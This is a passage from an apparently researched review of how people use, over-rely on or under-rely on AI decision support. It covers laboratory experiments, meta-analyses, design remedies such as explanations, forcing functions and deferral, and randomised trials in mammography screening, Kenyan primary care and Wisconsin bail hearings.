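The first problem arose before participants had any good advice to follow. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model's answers were likely to cover.

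The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

Information was also lost after a model had named the right condition. GPT-4o named it in about two-thirds of its conversations, but at most about a third of its users included a relevant condition in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of these were correct, so users had to choose among them. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39 percent were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

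These participants failed to use correct advice, but not necessarily because they were too sceptical, since they often had no way to tell which suggestion was right. Testing the models on exam questions, or having another language model play the patient, would not have revealed the problem. The models did better with simulated patients than with real people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted the real ones. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

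### Why people accept wrong advice

The oldest explanation is that people pay less attention when they have an aid. If it alerts them to every event, they have a reason to stop looking for events themselves, and Skitka's omission errors fit this well. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that image readers also became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer. But few of these experiments recorded what participants looked at, so most can't distinguish people who never checked from people who checked but weren't persuaded, since both give the same wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues, for instance, don't know whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

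Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In the pathology experiment, a statistical model of the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. These weights alone don't prove a bias, because nearly equal weights are sensible if the two estimates are about equally accurate. Better evidence comes from the images on which the AI was inaccurate. The experts partly recognised these bad predictions and were influenced less by them, but could not ignore them entirely.

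Advice also raises confidence. It clearly did so in the film experiments, and the pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI also moved further towards its predictions, but following the advice may have made them confident rather than the other way round. Confidence in their own unaided estimates was weakly associated with less reliance on the AI. Higher confidence is harmful if it stops someone from seeking a second opinion on a wrong answer.

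The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists ten seconds per image for half of the images. The weight they placed on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but they abandoned a right answer after wrong advice 19 times both with and without the time limit. Those errors averaged 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it, though with so few cases this difference is only suggestive. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made people rely more on automation, and others in which it made them rely less. One possible reason for the disagreement is that reading and considering advice also takes time, so hurried people may skip it.

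The evidence linking inexperience to over-reliance is more consistent. In both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, the least experienced readers did worst when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which in screening would mean more unnecessary recalls. Among the pathologists, reliance fell slightly with each step up in experience, although only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience.

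Experts may be more likely to reject a wrong suggestion because they are better at the task, or because they are more willing to disagree with a machine even when they are just as unsure as a novice. The mammography figures can't separate these explanations because they don't include how well each group would have done without advice. The difference matters for training, since a hospital could teach junior doctors to be more suspicious of AI fairly quickly, but teaching them to read mammograms well takes years.

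### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

These experiments are often criticised as unrealistic. The advice was wrong in 30 percent of the test cases for the radiologists, in half of the cases for the doctors who received altered recommendations, and almost always in the film experiments. Few organisations would keep a system that was wrong so often. Participants also worked through long series of cases in which mistakes could not harm patients, so they may have been less careful than usual.

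More wrong suggestions do lead to more errors in total, even if people accept each one equally often. In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events, but students who used it still did better overall because it helped them with the other 88. If they had kept responding in the same way, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 23 of the 100. An experiment in which the aid fails often can therefore make a useful system look harmful.

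It is much less clear whether frequent errors in an experiment also exaggerate how readily people accept a single wrong suggestion. People who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and be more careful than they would be with a system that fails once a month. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right. Trust fell slightly over the 21 cases in only one of the two series, and the two also differed in their cases and time limits. Without such feedback, as in the film experiments, people may not realise how often the advice is wrong.

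Experiments that find high error rates often use an unrealistic mix of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how breast radiologists respond to AI and a high share of cancers. Half of its mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with a few per thousand in ordinary screening. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images has good reason to look closely at all of them, and may be less willing to accept an all-clear than one who expects it in one image out of 200.

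The errors may also be unusual. A real system tends to fail on certain kinds of images, often those that people also find difficult, while an experimenter can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case. Planted errors could therefore be easier to notice than real ones. The pathology experiment avoided this problem by using a working model, and its experts still abandoned correct answers. The use of long series of cases is less of a concern for screening, where radiologists already read many images in a row, than for family doctors, who see one patient at a time.

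Even small payments changed how people used the AI. In the second film experiment, participants with money at stake asked it for help on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those without, and their accuracy was 17 percent rather than 10. That was still far below the 33 percent among participants with the same stakes and no AI. Students in a later flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy, although accountability had not significantly helped the pilots. These findings suggest that people would be more careful in real work, but payments of a few cents are too small to tell us how much more. Real consequences can also make people more likely to follow advice. For example, a radiologist may have to explain in court why they dismissed a correct warning, but probably won't have to explain following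 a false alarm.

A system's high error rate can make human oversight look better than it is. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants judged 66 percent of the recommendations correctly, while someone who accepted everything would have been right on 48 percent. If participants rejected right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as in the experiment, but with a system that was right 900 times out of 1,000, they would reject 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 148 of the 900 right ones. They would judge 802 correctly, compared with 900 if they accepted everything. People would probably trust a better system more and reject less of its advice, but their overrides would still do more harm than good unless they became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

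## Pooled experiments and tests of remedies

A single experiment is weak evidence about decision support in general, because how well people use advice depends on the task, the participants and how often the advice is wrong. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to find what they have in common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They selected these from 5,126 papers, and each of the 74 reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 comparisons.

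### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Some experiments count right answers, while others measure errors in dollars or minutes. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores:

g = J × (average with AI help − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that keeps small experiments from overstating the effect. If people with AI help get 70 percent of cases right, people alone get 65 percent, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, then g is about 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

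On average, the experiments found augmentation but not complementarity. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). With the standard deviation in the example, AI help would add 6.4 points to people's accuracy but leave them 2.3 points below the better of the two.

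Results varied widely around these averages. In 140 of 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy (44 percent), the person and AI together did better than either alone. About 98 percent of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system. The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies with such gains. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

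### Who was better alone

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and got these values of g.

| Better alone | Comparisons | Pair against people alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| People | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

People gained most from an AI that was better than they were, but they still performed well below it. Both values in the second row are the same because people are better than the AI in that case.

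In one of the included experiments, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people using an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, with the same interface and the same kind of participants. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. On bird photographs, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Accepting all the AI's advice would have given them four more right answers per 100 reviews and 17 fewer per 100 photographs.

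Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the example well, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for spotting the AI's mistakes, while someone who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species. But the researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the tasks on which people beat AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

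These experiments predate the language models that people consult today, and 65 of the 370 comparisons used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had prepared. If newer systems beat people on more tasks, more cases will belong in the first row of the table, where people improve but would do better still by accepting everything. There is some hope in the trend by year of publication, as the average g against the better of the two was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. But the last two figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and researchers may have chosen different tasks in later years.

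### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). They suspected that most participants never had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. A typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback.

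The table shows their estimates of g against the better of the two, with 95 percent credible intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Only those with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when participants got no feedback and with a gain when they did, though the interval for the gain is wide and includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check the AI's reliability. For example, a participant who sees which words the AI relied on, and then sees the right answer, might eventually notice that it misreads sarcasm.

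This evidence is only correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to. Studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Only four of the ten used explanations, and these contributed just 24 comparisons. One of the four, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), deliberately used an AI about as accurate as its participants, which makes it easier for a person and an AI together to outperform either alone. To account for such differences, Berger and colleagues added other features of the studies to their analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. With so few studies, though, they could not rule out that several features together explained the results.

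They also examined three datasets that recorded every case in order. Participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time only if they had informative signals to learn from. This is more direct evidence that learning matters. Learning would not help everywhere, since some settings, such as bail hearings, offer little feedback.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. As Berger and colleagues summarise it, many experiments don't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. Suppose a participant thinks a review is fake, the AI labels it genuine, and nobody has said how often the AI is right. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible if it is right 90 percent of the time and pointless if it is only guessing. The participant can't tell which is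 true, so it is unfair to call accepting the answer a bias if it turns out to be wrong.

The objection changes how we should interpret the losses, but participants still did worse than they could have done with better information. Users at work can be in the same position if their employer installs a system without measuring how often it is wrong on the cases they handle.

### Explanations

Designers have long hoped that explanations would help people spot bad advice. A common kind highlights the words in a text, or the areas of an image, that most influenced the AI's answer. If the highlighted part is irrelevant, the user should doubt the answer.

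Several early studies found that people did better with explanations. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, the AI 87.0 percent, and people with the AI 74.6 percent. In a study like this, anything that makes people accept more advice improves their results, even if it doesn't help them recognise mistakes.

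Bansal and colleagues tested explanations more fairly by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But they did not do significantly better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and harm largely cancelled out.

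Participants in this experiment also received feedback, according to Berger and colleagues, so feedback alone was not enough to make these explanations useful.

One possible remedy for over-reliance is to show the case against the AI's answer too. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that supported each of the two possible answers. This caused less over-reliance than highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer, but participants did worse overall. They then tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

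Explanations may fail partly because they make the system seem competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with advice from an AI, and gave some of them explanations. The explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also increased trust in the AI's competence and made people see it as more responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with more such mistakes. The researchers controlled only who saw explanations, not how much people trusted the AI, so the indirect effect is less certain than the direct one.

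In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that some explanations reduce over-reliance, and they argue that the effect depends on how hard the task is and how hard the explanation is to check. This fits the rule from the section on theory that checking is worthwhile only when its expected benefit outweighs the effort. Suppose a system flags a benefit claim because the income on the form differs from the tax record. If it displays both figures, a caseworker can confirm the discrepancy in seconds. If it instead displays 30 factors and their weights, the caseworker may have to redo the whole assessment to check the flag.

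Most explanations studied in the literature have not met this standard. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by almost the same margin with explanations (g = −0.25) as without them (g = −0.21).

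### Making people think first

If people don't examine explanations closely, a system can make it harder to skip that step. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before the final diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The researchers simulated an AI that recommended replacements and explained them. The first design required participants to answer before they saw the recommendation, then let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, two groups saw the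 recommendation and explanation immediately, and one group had no AI.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation immediately, but participants still accepted some wrong recommendations in cases where they would have done better alone.

The main drawback was that people disliked the designs, and they gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance the most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. If a design made a radiologist wait 30 seconds per case, reading 100 images a day would involve 50 minutes of waiting. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may do least for the staff who are least inclined to check.

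Asking people to answer first can also make them discount good advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked participants to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Those who always answered first and then saw an algorithm's prediction moved only about a third of the way towards it, although the algorithm was more accurate than they were on average. The radiologists in the knee study behaved similarly. Answering first is therefore a better remedy where over-reliance is the main problem than where people already reject too much advice.

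### Confidence displays

Showing how confident the AI is takes almost no extra time. In the pooled data from Vaccaro and colleagues, g for the human-AI combination against the better of the human or AI alone was −0.12 when participants saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found more over-reliance with two simpler designs than with the forcing designs. One of the simpler designs included a message with the AI's confidence, which appeared only when the AI was unsure.

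A confidence display can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that on questions about detecting deception, the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance (AUC of about 0.50). A user who focused on checking its low-confidence answers would not have caught more errors than one who checked answers at random.

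### Warnings from other models

A second opinion from different models may be more informative than the first model's own confidence. After their trial of wrong GPT-4o recommendations in Pakistan, described in the previous section, Qazi and colleagues tested this approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

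Physicians in the treatment group received a general reminder and a warning for each case. The reminder showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. Each warning showed a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating, which was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain of this size would close about half of the 14-point gap that wrong recommendations caused in the earlier trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and doctors. The interval also ranges from a very small benefit to a large one.

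The trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so it can't show whether one or the other, or both, made the difference. An overall score also can't show whether physicians rejected more of the correct recommendations.

The traffic light may look more useful in this experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations and the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In a real case, information misleading enough to fool ChatGPT may fool the other models too, and the light would then be green when the physician most needed a warning. A hospital would also have to pay for three extra models and measure how often their warnings were wrong.

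### Deferral

With all these remedies, a person still has to judge every recommendation. Deferral avoids this by having the system decide some cases itself and leave the rest to a person.

A deferral system needs two estimates for each case, x. One is m(x), the probability that the model's answer is right, and the other is h(x), the probability that the person's answer would be right. Developers learn the second from cases that people have already judged. The system gives the case to the person if

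h(x) > m(x)

and otherwise uses the model's answer. If both estimates were correct, the combination would do at least as well on average as the person or the model alone, because each case would go to whoever was more likely to get it right.

Hemmer and colleagues tested a system of this kind on images. Their model learned to classify each image and to predict how a person would classify it, and it handed people the images for which it predicted they would be more confident. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the combination was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone.

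Other ways of dividing the work have had mixed results. In one experiment, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback to an AI, which then made the assessment. These assessments were 93 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored slightly lower than summaries people wrote themselves (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7). Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. Their average g against the better of human or AI alone was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is too early to say whether the approach generally works.

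Deferral also has a limitation for decision support. When the system keeps a case, nobody reviews its answer, so the decision is automated.

The rule can also become outdated when people's skills change. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of blurred scans and doctors were right on 85 percent when the developers collected their data, so the system sends blurred scans to doctors. If the doctors' accuracy later falls to 70 percent, the system will still send them these scans, and they will get ten fewer right per 100 than the model would. An improvement may be even harder to notice. If doctors become better than the model at reading clear scans, nobody will find out, because the system no longer sends them any. A hospital could avoid this by sending doctors a random sample of all scans and regularly updating h(x).

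### Advice only when it should help

With selective advice, a person makes every decision but sees the system's advice only in some cases. In the experiment by Noti and Chen, participants first predicted each defendant's risk alone. A second model then used the defendant's description, the algorithm's prediction and the participant's prediction to estimate whether the algorithm would be more accurate than the participant. If so, the participant saw the algorithm's prediction and could change their answer.

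Noti and Chen trained this second model on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. All the defendants had been released, so the records showed whether they had broken the terms of their release. Noti and Chen labeled a training example "advise" if the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person, which happened a third of the time.

They then tested the system on 1,096 new participants, who judged 50 defendants each. The quadratic score is one minus the squared error, so predicting a 30 percent risk of noncompliance scores 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not. For the error rates, the researchers counted predictions above 30 percent as high risk.

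| When participants saw the advice | Quadratic score | Compliant defendants rated high risk | Violators rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the learned rule chose to show it | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Participants with the learned rule saw the advice for only 37 percent of defendants but scored higher than those who always saw it. The algorithm alone scored slightly higher still, at about 0.80, though these participants did slightly better than the algorithm on a score that doesn't square the errors. No real system could match the last row, since it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much a better rule might add.

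The learned rule also changed which mistakes people made. In Noti and Chen's data, 326 of every 1,000 defendants broke the terms of their release. Among 1,000 such defendants, participants with the learned rule would wrongly rate about 102 fewer compliant defendants as high risk than participants who always saw the advice, but would miss about 31 more violators. Constant advice is therefore better for anyone who considers a missed violator more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the learned rule has the better score.

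Unlike a fixed deferral rule, selective advice can adapt as people change. As participants' first predictions caught up with the algorithm's, the learned rule showed them less advice. But their predictions improved only slightly when measured against what defendants actually did. Some of the apparent progress was probably imitation, because copying the algorithm's prediction gets the same accuracy score. The rule also learned from other people's mistakes, so it might give unnecessary advice to a judge who knew something important that earlier participants had not.

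People followed advice more closely when they saw less of it. Participants who saw advice only when the learned rule selected it moved 81 percent of the way towards the algorithm's advice on average, compared with 32 percent for those who always saw it. Selective advice may therefore reduce under-reliance, but any wrong advice that is shown could do more harm. The participants were online workers, so these results do not show that judges would react in the same way.

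### Two suggestions instead of one

Xu and colleagues tested deferral on a much wider range of tasks, with 1,886 questions that included science, long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants without special expertise answered them. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer of a few participants was right 49.9 percent.

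The simplest of their rules used the model's answer if the model's confidence was above a threshold, and the participants' answer otherwise. Other rules also took the participants' confidence into account. The best combination answered 69.3 percent of the 952 questions correctly, about four more than the model alone. The study was too small to tell whether such a small gain was real.

Even a perfect rule could have gained only 8.9 percentage points, because there were few questions that the model got wrong and people got right. The rules achieved very little of that gain, since the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught many more errors on the science questions.

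Xu and colleagues then tried to help people answer the questions on which the model was least confident. In their "top-2" design, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The model alone reached 37.7 percent, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested.

Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Participants also tended to stick with the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. The design helped when a suggestion made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text.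 On tedious questions, some participants used the suggestions to avoid reading the text.

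## Randomised trials in working hospitals, clinics and courts

Randomised trials in working services study decisions with serious consequences as staff make them. In a hospital or a child protection office, accepting a wrong answer from an AI system can leave a tumour untreated or a child in danger, whereas a participant in an experiment loses a few cents at most. Staff use the system on a randomly chosen set of cases and handle the rest without it, so the two groups of cases should be otherwise alike. Researchers can then compare outcomes such as whether patients recover.

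These trials measure the effect of introducing a particular system in a particular place. If outcomes don't improve, the model may be inaccurate, it may fit badly into the working day (for example, by giving advice too late), or staff may ignore good advice. Outcome figures alone can't show which of these happened, so a trial is far more informative if researchers also record the advice and how staff responded to it.

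### Mammography screening in Sweden

In the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard procedure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

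The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are tumours the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the examination. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cases.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
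| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new procedure was worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed beforehand, in this case 20 percent. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so the new procedure met the criterion for non-inferiority.

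The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 11 fewer cases with AI, which Lund University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Accepting a possible small increase makes sense only if the procedure has other benefits. According to Lund University, it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers at screening.

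The sensitivity figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have harmed the patient. Finding any of these cancers raises sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Results from the next round of screening would help show how many of the early diagnoses were useful.

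Almost all of the reduction in workload came from the rule for allocating readers and did not depend on the radiologists agreeing with any advice. Standard reading takes 200 readings per 100 women. If a tenth of the women have a score of 10, the new procedure takes 20 readings for them and 90 for the others. The total is 110, which is 45 percent fewer.

MASAI therefore tested both a new way of dividing radiologists' attention and the use of scores and marks to guide it. No group of women had two readers with AI at every score, or a single reader without AI, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two changes. But taking away a reader should not lead to more diagnoses, so the higher detection rate probably came from the scores and marks, which showed radiologists where to look more closely.

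The unchanged specificity is some evidence against over-reliance. If the radiologists had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have recalled about 10 percent of healthy women. They recalled 1.5 percent of them, so they dismissed most of the high scores. If they had become careless about low scores, interval cancers should have increased, but there is no sign of a large increase.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

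Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often can't consult a senior doctor, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The officers worked at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private company. During each consultation, GPT-4o read what the officer had entered in the patient's record and suggested changes to the diagnosis or treatment. A green light meant it had found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. Officers didn't have to write a question, but the model had only the information they entered.

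This was a cluster trial. The researchers randomised officers, and each officer's patients formed a cluster. An officer who uses the tool for only some patients may remember its advice when treating the others. Keeping each officer in one group avoids this but makes the trial less precise. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients of different officers. Agweyu and colleagues therefore planned for one and a half times as many patients.

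The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or turned out to have a condition that the officer had missed. Research assistants phoned the patients without knowing which officers had the tool, and a panel of doctors judged each reported failure. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis covered 9,347.

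Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The odds ratio was about 1.08 before adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, and 0.77 after it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool.

The two results can differ in direction because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with it and 585 without. The following invented example shows the effect such an imbalance can have.

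| | Patients without the tool | Failures | Patients with the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 3,000 | 96 (3.2%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 70 (1.8%) | 4,000 | 104 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients with it go to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjustment largely removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but it depends on a statistical model based on only 196 failures. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which is less impressive than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

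Because there were so few failures, the trial is more informative about harm than about benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more, so a substantial increase is unlikely. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which is reasonable in absolute terms, since treatment failed for only about 20 patients per 1,000. The relative benefit could still be large, because the lower limit of the odds ratio, 0.55, corresponds to preventing almost half of all failures.

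The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, which was ambitious. Preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would be well worth the model's running cost of 4 US cents per patient, but confirming an effect of that size would take a larger trial. Rare harms are even harder to study. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went to hospital, far too few to show whether the tool affects the risk.

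Under-reliance may have limited the benefit. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response clinically justified in 284 cases.

Officers with the tool wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times those of officers without it. An earlier review of patient records from the same clinics also linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be the model's text. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

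### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge at each bail hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor score described earlier. The PSA rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a payment.

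Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of hearings when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when the judge had. Most of the agreement was therefore not due to the advice, which on balance changed only about one decision in 18.

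To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers looked at two kinds of error: imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing someone on a signature who then misses court or commits a crime. Nobody can count the first kind directly because of selective labels, but randomisation still makes it possible to measure the difference between the two groups.

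Suppose the judge sees 1,000 defendants without the score and 1,000 with it. Each group should contain about the same unknown number, W, of people who would behave well after release on a signature. If the judge releases 600 of them without the score and 620 with it, the number who receive unnecessary cash bail falls from W − 600 to W − 620. The score has prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever W is. The court's records show the number of errors of the second kind, because the judge released those defendants.

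In the real data, the score made no significant difference to either kind of error, whether the outcome was missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes.

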